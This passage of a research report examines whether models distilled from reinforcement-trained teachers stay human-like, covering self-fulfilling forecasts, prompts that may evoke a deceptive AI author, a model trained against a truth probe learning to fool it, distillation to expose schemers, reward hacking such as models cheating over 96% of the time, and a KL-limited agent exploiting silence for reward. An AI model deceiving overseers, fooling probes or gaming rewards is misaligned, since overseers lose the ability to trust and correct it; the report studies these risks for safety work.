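probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous models at any level of loss before training, and C is how much training can increase that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors in the same direction. That reasoning assumes an honest target. If an ordinary predictor were trained to copy a dangerous policy, nearly every model at the lowest level of loss would be dangerous, so R would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless.

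Even a predictor trained only on human data can affect what it predicts once it is in use. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts a share price for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. A model that optimizes only for the accuracy of its current answer would still have a reason to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts. Training on historical data doesn't teach a model whether to consider or ignore its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues add that predicting text influenced by a close predecessor is close to self-reference. The mixed base model's corpus may well contain such text.

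### The human range

Cohen and Hutter's main argument can also be made about a model that imitates a reinforcement-trained policy instead of a person. No reinforcement-trained model has gained total control over humanity either, so an imitator that did would be a poor imitation of anything in its training data. This argument has some force when the teacher is a present-day model, especially one whose reinforcement training covered only short, checkable questions.

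But the original argument also relied on how much people know about people, including what nearly all of them would refuse to do if they had the chance. We know much less about what a reinforced policy would do with opportunities that never came up in its training. Cohen and Hutter themselves contrast imitation learners with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they regard as a real extinction risk. If the teacher were such an agent, copying it more accurately would make the clone more dangerous.

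Imitation doesn't limit ability to the human level either. A model that isn't trained to exceed its demonstrators can still match them, and the demonstrators need not be human. AlphaZero's network learned to copy the results of its own searches and became far stronger than any human player.

This also weakens Cohen and Hutter's reply to a scenario by Gwern Branwen. In the scenario, a language model comes to treat its recent actions as the opening of a story about a superintelligence and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imagined author is a person, who doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story won't contain a plan that works. That is convincing for a model of human fiction, but a model that has also learned from traces of expert hacking might write a plan with some working parts.

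The argument that a model will stay near the human range is strongest for the retrained checkpoint. On prompts unlike the traces, its behaviour still comes mostly from pretraining on human data, and filtering can remove some of the teacher's worst behaviour from the traces. But *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports that students imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks, while the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. A checkpoint could therefore learn both skill and caution from its teacher, then lose more of the caution than the skill in unfamiliar situations.

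The safety argument for predictors needs both conduct and ability to stay near the human range. Bengio and colleagues warn that human-like drives combined with superhuman ability could be dangerous. A model pretrained on human data and then distilled from a reinforced model can easily end up with that combination, because traces from a strong teacher can raise its ability well beyond that of the people it learned from while leaving those drives in place.

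### Prompting for a safe author

Hubinger and colleagues treat a prompt as an observation. The model infers what kind of author and situation would have produced the words, then predicts how that author would continue. They gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution. A better prompt can therefore lead the model to imitate a better author.

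The same inference can also point to an AI as the author, which is the main danger they see in their own proposal. Another GPT-3.5 model attributed an article it had written on the future of AI to "an AI writer", though they note that the model's fine-tuning may have biased it towards saying so. They expect the problem to grow as AI gets better. For example, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game of chess changed from two exceptional human players in 1990 to a computer by 2022.

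A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen in the mixed base model. Suppose reinforced models wrote 10% of the worked solutions in the corpus. The prompt implies a standard that 60% of their solutions meet, compared with 2% of human ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a reinforced model is the author of a solution at that standard is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 77%

If the prompt asks for something that only 0.1% of human solutions achieve but 60% of AI models' solutions do, the share of qualifying solutions written by AI models rises to over 98%. The more ability a user asks for, the less likely the predictor is to predict a human author.

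The extreme case that Hubinger and colleagues consider is a model predicting what a malign superintelligence would write. If someone asks for a complete solution to alignment dated a year from now, the model may predict text that a deceptive AI would write to manipulate its readers. This is because people are so unlikely to find a solution that quickly that a deceptive AI may be the more probable author. The training corpus need not contain any example of such an AI, and the predictor need not be superintelligent, since even its best guess at what a manipulator would write could do harm. Predicting the future is dangerous if misaligned AI is likely to exist in it, and if such AI is unlikely, the world was already fairly safe. They conclude that careful prompting would not reduce the overall risk without some way around this problem.

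They consider many ways around it. A developer could tag every training document with its date and source, so that a prompt can specify a time or website with few AI authors. Users could also request only what some conceivable group of people could produce, and stop raising the standard once the answers stop improving, because a request beyond the model's ability adds risk for no benefit.

Another option is to remove AI-written text from the corpus, hoping the model learns never to predict an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues see several problems with this. If any AI text gets through the filter, "never predict an AI" no longer fits the data. Nobody knows how to control which rule the model learns about its camera, and a malign AI could get people to write text that serves its goals. Microsoft tried this kind of filtering for MAI-Thinking-1, but the filter's error rates are unknown.

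Prompting is most useful with the mixed base model, which has learned from many human authors and could learn to distinguish them from machines if the data were accurately labeled. A prompt that calls for long reasoning will make the retrained checkpoint imitate the teacher, however human the prompt sounds, because no other source in the training data reasons at such length. This matters because Hubinger and colleagues say that trusting a model's step-by-step reasoning requires knowing what sort of reasoner it is predicting.

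With the clone, a prompt can only select among the teacher's behaviours, so a request for a careful human scientist gets the teacher's imitation of one. Even if reinforcement turned the teacher into a predictor of one particular character, it may be unclear which one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness fits "a very helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. The clone inherits that ambiguity, and more copying can't resolve it because both characters would have written the same text.

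### Two models with identical outputs

A thought experiment suggests that the clone, which has so far looked about as risky as its teacher, could be safer even if it says exactly the same things. The thought experiment comes from the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, had defended that work and doubted the common view that RLHF is less safe than imitation at a given level of usefulness.

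A commenter had argued that fine-tuning can give a model its own goals and so lead it to fight its overseers, whereas a predictor steered only by its prompt does not fight them. Christiano asked what kind of fighting this meant. He also asked what an overseer could do about one model that would not work on the other, since both produce actions that should have certain effects. The idea seemed to him like anthropomorphism or magical thinking.

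The commenter answered with two pairs of models. For the first pair, a developer uses a truth probe, a tool that estimates how truthful a model is being from its internal activations. The developer trains one model by reinforcement, with the probe's reading as the reward, and then trains a second model, without the probe, to imitate the first model's output almost perfectly. The commenter expects the first model to get higher truthfulness readings than the second, although both write nearly the same text.

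The losses explain why. The copy's loss, −log π(y | x), depends on the activations only through the output probabilities, so two networks with the same output probabilities have the same loss even if a probe would read their activations differently. The rewarded model's objective includes the probe's reading, so training favours any change in the activations that raises that reading, including changes that only fool the probe. The commenter says the rewarded model fights its overseers a little, because its weights interfere with attempts to understand it, while the copy does not fight them at all.

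The commenter makes the same point with two more extreme hypothetical models. RLHF for apparent honesty has somehow made the first deceptive. The second simulates the world in something close to physical detail, and its prompt leads it to simulate a process that writes the same deceptive text. The commenter argues that this simulator has no more motive to deceive than the laws of physics have when a real person lies, and that anyone who inspected it would see how the lie was actually produced.

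Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano raised two different worries, both about selection. An AI selected for high reward might disempower humanity to get that reward, and an AI with other ambitious goals might choose low-loss actions so that gradient descent preserves it. The second worry applies to predictors as much as to policies trained with reinforcement learning.

Christiano also saw no important safety advantage in predicting internet text over predicting human demonstrators in a laboratory. The commenter agreed and worried instead about training that departs from calibrated prediction of people. Christiano thought some ways of getting useful work from a model of web text were much worse than fine-tuning it on demonstrations. Two examples were telling the model that a future AGI was the author and asking it which action would lead to a given result.

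If the outputs are identical on every prompt, any harm done through them is identical too, as Christiano's question implied. The models can still differ in how they respond to further training and in what an overseer learns by looking inside them, so the copy is better for a developer who relies on probes.

But the commenter's broader argument, that the prediction loss counteracts any bias towards a goal, holds only for biases that make the model's predictions differ from its training data. When that data is the output of a deceptive model, an honest answer raises the loss.

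The assumption that the copy's activations are clean may also be wrong. If both models start from the same weights, training the copy to match the rewarded model's outputs tends to move its weights partly in the same direction as the rewarded model's, as the calculation behind subliminal learning showed. The copy might then learn to fool the probe even though it was never trained against it. Researchers could test this by making copies from the same starting weights and from different ones, and comparing the probe's readings on each with the truth. They would also need to check that the outputs are identical, which in practice they can do only for the prompts they try.

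### Counting by loss or by source

Byrnes classifies training by the source of its data, so fine-tuning on reasoning traces from another company's reinforcement-trained model counts as reinforcement learning. Byrnes adds that the right way to classify such cases depends on what one is trying to find out. Byrnes wants to know whether reasoning traces will stay readable, what language models will be able to do, and how well their behavior will match human interests. The answer to each question depends heavily on whether the training text came from people or from reinforcement learning.

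Byrnes treated the case as a rare exception. His central case was a company that pretrains on human web text and applies reinforcement in its own environments. Recipes like Nemotron 3 Ultra's have made the exception an ordinary way to build a model.

The rule follows from Byrnes's explanation of why language models behave well, which is that they get some niceness from imitating people and reinforcement dilutes it. A student that imitates reinforced traces is copying text that has already lost some of that niceness. If this counted as ordinary imitation, a developer could use reinforcement to dilute the niceness in a teacher as much as it liked, then report that the student was never trained on rewards.

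There is a good case for classifying a model as a predictor by its training loss rather than by the source of its data. The loss is easier to check than the history of a scraped web page. It also marks a real difference, since a student without a reward of its own has no way to search for new exploits. Almost any recent web corpus contains some chatbot output, so a strict source rule would leave hardly any predictors, and a loose one needs a threshold that Byrnes doesn't give.

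Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without burdening imitation learners. If regulators identified imitation learners by their loss, a company could train a restricted agent in private, distil it, and release the student under the lighter rules. Cohen and Hutter's argument wouldn't support that exemption because it applies only to models that imitate humans, so a regulator would have to check who the demonstrators were.

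Byrnes therefore has the better rule for judging a model's conduct. The loss is still the right thing to examine when judging whether a model could have discovered a new exploit during its own training. A retrained checkpoint may deserve little trust to avoid habits its teacher already had, but more to avoid habits that nobody has yet reinforced.

### Breaking up a coherent agent

If copying a reinforced model can carry over its skills without all of its internals, developers might deliberately use distillation to make models safer. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* starts with a strong model that its developers suspect is seriously misaligned. They have it write traces, then use those traces to train a weaker model that they trust. The obvious choice for the weaker model is the strong model's base model. Distillation usually costs far less than the original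 reinforcement, so the developers can try it several times.

The main benefit is control over the data. Suppose a model became capable only by training in environments where it often hacked its reward, and this taught it to scheme, meaning to secretly work against its developers. The developers may be able to train it not to hack on a chosen set of tasks, even if it still schemes. They could then collect its traces on those tasks, delete any remaining hacks, and train the base model on the rest. This filter doesn't need to be as reliable as one used during reinforcement, because reinforcement would train the model to get past the filter.

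More speculatively, Redwood Research suggests that even if reinforcement produced a single coherent agent with one plan, the distilled model might act as if it were drawing from many possible agents that behave alike on the distillation tasks but differ elsewhere. Some of those agents would have poor strategies. If one in ten revealed itself under inspection, and each session were a fresh draw, the probability of exposing at least one in 50 sessions would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. A coherent schemer with a single careful strategy might never reveal itself. The predicted schemers would also have no direct control over the model's activations, and perhaps none over how it generalises from later training.

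Fresh draws also carry a risk, even though many inconsistent schemers are easier to catch than a single consistent one. Hubinger and colleagues observe that if each sample independently has a probability p of coming from a deceptive agent, a user should expect to encounter one after about 1/p samples.

The approach could fail if the filter misses subtle sabotage, or if the student predicts the teacher so well that it reproduces even the teacher's rare failures on unfamiliar prompts. Training on the traces could also rebuild much of the teacher's internal structure, even if no single trace looks bad. This last failure is a serious concern because, in the experiments on inherited traits, hidden traits passed most reliably between models with the same starting weights. Distilling back into the original base model, the version of the proposal that needs the least compute, meets that condition.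 The proposal also needs a base model that isn't coherently misaligned. Redwood Research considers that a good assumption for base models not much more powerful than those that existed when the piece appeared, but it becomes harder to check as more of the pretraining corpus comes from models trained with reinforcement learning.

If the student is predicting a schemer, a developer could train it to imitate people or a weaker, trusted model, and then use a little reinforcement to restore the ability it lost. In one variant, the developer labels the strong model's traces as coming from a possibly misaligned AI and the trusted model's traces as coming from an aligned one, then applies reinforcement only under the aligned label. The reinforcement might lead the student to imitate the schemer again, since it selects for capable behaviour, and the schemer's behaviour is the most capable that the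 student can imitate.

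## Measuring how much reinforcement a model has absorbed

Sorting models by training loss or by data source gives a yes-or-no answer, and few current models count as purely imitative under either rule. An analyst could instead measure how much reinforcement a model has absorbed. Three possible measures are how much reward raised the model's success on a task, how far its outputs have moved from those of a model of human text, and how much of its training data came from reinforced models. Any of these can be low even when reward has changed the model in an important way.

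### Bits of selection

Suppose a stage of training raises the probability that a model completes some task from p to q. The bits of selection from that stage are

bits = log₂(q / p)

so each doubling of the probability counts as one bit. Bits from successive stages add up, which makes it possible to divide the credit for an ability among them.

In a 2026 essay arguing that language models are still mostly powered by imitation, Byrnes gives an invented example in which imitation raises the chance of completing a task from about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, and reinforcement then raises it to 90%. Counting each doubling of the probability as one bit, imitation supplies about 322 bits and reinforcement about 10. Imitation therefore accounts for 97% of the bits, although without reinforcement the model would fail 999 times in 1,000. Byrnes doesn't dispute that the last ten bits matter in practice.

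One reason to think real models resemble the example is how little a reward tells the model. Recorded text provides a target at every token, while a pass/fail check provides at most one bit per answer, and only about 0.01 bits when the pass rate is 0.1%. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training, so checks on their correctness could have conveyed at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte. Byrnes estimates that reinforcement might supply only 0.01% of the information in training even if it used half the compute. (These are bits of information received during training, a different quantity from the gain on a task.)

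Byrnes also points out that AI companies still pay for text for models to imitate, and that reasoning traces are mostly readable so far. If reward alone shaped the traces, nothing would keep them in ordinary language. But developers also select for readability, as DeepSeek did when it built R1, so readable traces are weaker evidence of light reinforcement than they seem.

The main objection, which a reader put to Byrnes, is that a few bits can determine a model's goals and dispositions. Much of what pretraining supplies is facts with no bearing on alignment, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. A goal can be very short. The phrase "maximise the test score" takes 184 bits as plain text, and the checks on R1-Zero's answers could have conveyed nearly 30,000 times as much. In Countdown-Code, two models went from hardly ever cheating to cheating more than 96% of the time. A rise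 from 1% to 96% takes only 6.6 bits.

Byrnes replies that pretraining supplies goals as well as facts. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat, and once the model can use tools, the same expectation can produce goal-seeking behaviour that still derives from people. That is a fair point, but the total number of bits still doesn't measure safety. Bits counted on a mathematics task show where the mathematical ability came from, so an analyst who wants to know how much reward changed a model's honesty has to count bits on honesty. Byrnes accepts that a comparatively small amount of reinforcement already causes obvious alignment problems, and considers this a bad sign for models that will receive more.

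### How much reinforcement adds to a base model

Byrnes supports the small figure for reinforcement partly with studies of repeated sampling. These studies measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a base model solves a problem about once in 1,024 attempts, even perfect reinforcement can add only ten bits on that problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The reinforced models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as k, the number of attempts per problem, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reinforced version at k = 128. To rule out lucky guesses,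 the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. Unlike RLVR, distillation from a stronger teacher extended the range of problems a model could solve.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement. After prolonged training, their models solved some problems that the base model failed to solve in any number of attempts. Byrnes isn't convinced, because the published curves stop at 256 attempts and the problems seem to need long answers. In the earlier example of a 20-step solution, raising the chance of taking each step correctly from 10% to 95% adds 65 bits, even though the base model could already take every step.

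Longer answers also increase imitation's share of the credit. If random text had a 10⁻²⁰ chance of getting each step right, imitation would contribute about 1,260 bits over the 20 steps, and reinforcement would contribute 5% of the total.

Both studies are from 2025 and used open models, and Byrnes warns against relying too heavily on such results. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. It reports that RLVR made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, including problems from a held-out benchmark. A larger number became unsolvable over the same training, so the gains did not show up in the average.

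*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to borderline problems, which the base model solves only occasionally. A small group of samples may contain no correct answer to such a problem, and training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it samples the right one. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise interprets the crossing curves as a sign that training moves probability between prompts, not as evidence of an absolute ceiling.

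The finding about averages has held up better than the claim of a ceiling. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes small-scale runs in which reinforcement raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points and lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three points.

The form of the reward also affects how much a model absorbs. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a behaviour that a small Qwen model produced about 0.5% of the time. A reward for the complete behaviour taught it nothing, while a dense reward, which gave credit for partial progress, raised the rate to nearly 50%, a gain of 6.6 bits. On a reasoning task, dense rewards led the model to combine partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference. But the designer of a dense reward has to know which steps deserve credit, so part of the selection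 comes from their knowledge of the solution.

Rewarding final answers works poorly for rare behaviour because the model seldom produces a solution to reward. A solution b bits away from certainty turns up about once in 2ᵇ samples, so the whole 20-step solution would turn up about once in 10²⁰. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case any method using outcome rewards may need exponentially many checks to improve much on the base model. Reinforcement can avoid needing so many checks if the model learns the steps on shorter problems, because each step needs only about three bits.

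Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement adds abilities depends on the state of the base model. If the model can already sample full solutions, reinforcement amplifies them. If it has the component skills but can't sample a full solution, the difficulty is combining them. If it lacks the skills, it must first acquire them. Qu studied this using synthetic tasks on three small models. The results suggest that ten bits is a reasonable figure for the first case but a poor guide to the other two.

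### When reward selected the imitated text

Some recipes make the credit hard to divide. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five open models in three rounds, each with three steps:

1. They drew 256 answers to each problem to find the limit of what the model could solve.
2. They chose 20 problems, ten that the model solved only after many attempts and ten just beyond its reach, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions.
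3. They ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

The second step gives GRPO some correct answers to reinforce on problems where every sample would otherwise fail. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The models learned the new solutions through imitation, and reinforcement then made them produce those solutions reliably. If the teacher was itself trained with reinforcement, both parts would count as reinforcement under Byrnes's counting rule.

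Reinforcement from self-training is easier to measure. A model that learns to imitate its own passing answers exactly gains log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 10%, that is 3.3 bits. This information comes from the verifier, even though the model is trained with a likelihood loss.

When the teacher is a separate model, measuring how much of its reinforcement a student has absorbed requires training two students, one on traces from the teacher's base model and one on traces from the reinforced teacher. Suppose a student solves 1% of a set of problems before fine-tuning, 20% after fine-tuning on the base model's traces, and 80% after fine-tuning on the reinforced teacher's traces. Imitating the reinforced teacher adds 6.3 bits. Imitating the base model, which has no reward in its history, adds 4.3 bits, so the other 2 come from the teacher's reinforcement.

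The same correction applies to pretraining. Suppose the base model in Byrnes's example reached 0.1% only because its corpus contained reinforced models' traces, and would otherwise have reached 0.001%. Then 6.6 of the 322 bits credited to imitation came from another developer's reward. Reinforcement's total rises from about 10 bits to about 16, and its share from 3% to 5%. Imitation still accounts for far more of the model's ability, even though the traces had a hundredfold effect. But the whole change in a disposition such as cheating may be only six or seven bits, so the same correction could show that reinforcement contributed more than imitation.

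### Distance from a model of human text

The second candidate, KL divergence, compares a model's outputs with those of a reference model trained only on human writing. The measure is KL(π ‖ π_H), averaged over a set of prompts, where π is the model under study and π_H is the reference. It doesn't require choosing a task in advance. Because the measure depends only on outputs, the clone from the last section gets the same score as its teacher.

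For one round of exact selection, this measure equals the first. If π⁺ is the success-conditioned distribution, then KL(π⁺ ‖ π) = log(1/p), which is the number of bits the verifier supplied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) extends the idea to graded rewards. The best policy under a KL penalty is a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The KL divergence then measures how far that evidence moved the model.

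A suitable reference is hard to find. Human text contains little long deliberation, so any model that reasons at length will look very different from it, whether or not reward has changed how the model acts. An average can also hide rare behaviour, because a model that matches the reference on all but one prompt in a million will score low even if it does something terrible on that prompt.

A deeper problem for developers who rely on a KL penalty is that staying close to a predictor of trusted behaviour doesn't reliably restrain a capable agent. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows this. The paper, which Cohen and Hutter wrote with Bengio and Russell, examines reinforcement that starts from an imitator, whereas Cohen and Hutter's safety case covered pure imitation.

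A careful predictor is uncertain in new situations, so it gives small probabilities to some actions that the demonstrators would never take. Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button, but the predictor gives the press a probability of 0.5%. An agent that matches the predictor exactly will press the button 0.5% of the time, and its KL divergence is zero from the predictor but infinite from the person. An agent seeking reward can go further and look for actions that the predictor has failed to rule out.

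The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. It applies when something happens for the first time in the agent's history. From then on, some policy achieves nearly the maximum reward while its total KL divergence from the predictor stays below a bound of about

K(reward) + K(event) + K(value) + constant

bits. K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, and the value term covers a number used to set how much reward the policy must achieve. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on acting or on how safely the demonstrators behaved.

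The proof works by constructing a twin for every hypothesis about the demonstrators:

1. The twin predicts exactly what the original hypothesis predicts until the new event occurs. After that it predicts reward-maximising actions.
2. Its program needs only Δ extra bits, to describe the event and the search for high reward, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Earlier data can't favour the original over the twin, since both have made the same predictions.
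4. The predictor therefore gives the switch a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), and an agent that switches pays at most about Δ bits in total.

With Δ at 20 bits, the predictor assigns the switch a probability of about one in a million. Those 20 bits count against the agent only once, and it can then pursue reward indefinitely. More demonstrations help very little. They use up the simplest new events, so the remaining ones take longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

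The researchers looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. A copy of the base model played a student in a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement played the teacher. The teacher's reward was a small classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

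With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the initial switch to silence, and staying silent added little. The teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the 256-token conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of it on the same switch and went silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the base model's conversations over the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons, and over the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

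A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's remarks with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model of human text but more than 10 nats from human behaviour.

The experiment shows a reinforced agent taking advantage of the probability a predictor gives to simple behaviour, even when people would seldom behave that way. It doesn't confirm the theorem, because Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian predictor, and silence would be simple even if it weren't the best way to earn this reward. The researchers also ran only a few agents and discarded one that had learned poorly.

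As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic predictor. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true hypothesis is in the set, an agent's KL divergence from this predictor is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrators, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for a person.

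A large KL divergence therefore shows that something has changed the model's outputs, but a small one doesn't show that the model still behaves like a human. A small value is even less informative when the reference model's corpus includes text from reinforcement-trained models. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million probability in human text, adopting it adds about 20 bits to the divergence. If machine traces in the corpus raise that probability to 1%, adopting it adds only about 6.6 bits.

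### The share of training data by provenance

The third candidate measure is the fraction of training tokens that came from reinforced models. Calculating it requires good records but no experiments on the finished model. However, some tokens influence a model far more than others. Fewer than 200 hacks among 15,599 examples were enough to prepare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to cheat. DeepSeek's second fine-tuning set for R1 contained about 4.3 billion tokens, which would be less than 0.1% of a pretraining corpus the size of Olmo 3's.

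The share also depends on which text counts. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining, it is 46% if all synthetic text counts and somewhere between 0.2% and 15% if only reinforced reasoning does. It also leaves out on-policy distillation, in which the teacher only scores the text. Reporting the share separately for each stage and kind of text would help with the first two problems, but the third requires a record of which model scored the text.

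### A record for each model

No single number is adequate, so an analyst could keep a short record with six entries. The record is a synthesis made for this report, not an established standard.

- **Loss:** what each training stage minimised or maximised.
- **Generator:** who or what produced the text.
- **Selector:** what decided which text to keep, or scored it.
- **Selection strength:** how many outputs the developer drew for each one kept, or the equivalent in bits.
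- **Time span of the reward:** how much activity came before the verdict, from one short answer to a long session of work.
- **Rounds:** how many cycles of generation and selection lie behind the model, including those in its teachers' training.

The time span matters because the worst fears about reinforcement concern agents that plan over long periods, and rewarding one short answer gives a model little practice at such planning. The number of rounds also matters, because a small bias in the selector compounds with each round.

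Four models from earlier sections show how the record works: one of the small Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained by distillation, Tencent's robot model after its clean restart but before its last round of reinforcement, the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the finished MAI-Thinking-1.

| Entry | R1-Distill student | Tencent after restart | Ultra base model | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
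| Loss | Likelihood | Likelihood | Likelihood | Likelihood, reward, likelihood, reward |
| Generator | People, then a reinforced DeepSeek model | People, programs, then Tencent's reinforced model | People; other models for 46% of tokens | People, then Microsoft's own models |
| Selector | Answer checks, some by DeepSeek-V3 | Reward threshold, AI judge, agreement | Mostly quality and format filters | Code tests, AI judges, reward models |
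| Selection strength | About 600,000 correct reasoning samples kept; number drawn unknown | Four traces drawn per question; about a million kept | Unknown; varies by dataset | Up to about 3.3 bits per problem at a time |
| Time span of reward | Mostly one answer | One answer | Set by the generators' developers | One answer to a long coding task |
| Rounds | Two, both in the teacher's line | One, in the teacher | At least one, in some generators | Several, across more than one base model |

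The figure of 3.3 bits for MAI-Thinking-1 is log₂(1/p), where p is the model's 10% solve rate on the hardest problems Microsoft used. Training repeats this many times, so the total is larger.

The record distinguishes the first three models, which are the same kind of thing when judged by loss alone. A reward check directly selected the reasoning text used to train the DeepSeek and Tencent models, while much of Ultra's synthetic text is reworded web pages that no reward selected. The finished MAI-Thinking-1 has had the most reinforcement of its own, but Microsoft controlled every selector and can inspect it. A reader worried about an inherited exploit would check the selectors first, while one worried about long-term planning would start with the time span.

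Selection strength is the entry most often missing. A developer could supply it by publishing how many outputs were generated and how many were kept for each dataset.

### What the EU counts

European rules already require something close to the first of those numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include compute used to generate synthetic data in this total, provided the data isn't publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, a selection worth 3.3 bits in the terms used above, the compute for all 100 counts.

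A lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives that figure after this year's amendments to the Act. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so they exclude compute used to generate synthetic data.

Even the larger total leaves out most of the compute that an analyst of reinforcement would want to count. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models and, in distillation, the parent model. They also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public data. If a company distils a heavily reinforced parent model and keeps the parent's outputs private, it must count the compute used to generate those outputs but not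 the compute used to train the parent.

Generating text takes comparatively little compute, about two operations per active parameter per token. A teacher with 35 billion active parameters would need about 3 × 10²⁰ operations to write 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.003% of the systemic-risk threshold. Discarding nine samples for each one kept would raise this to only 0.03%, but could change the student's behaviour a great deal.

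The guidelines use compute as a rough proxy for capability and generality and aren't meant to measure reinforcement. The paperwork is still useful, because providers near the threshold need to know how much data they generated, including what they discarded. The EU's template for public summaries of training data also includes details of synthetic data generation, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*.

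The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that enforcement will follow them, and fines have been possible since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. If the Office also asked providers how many samples they kept and what selected them, the answers would fill most of the gaps in the record.
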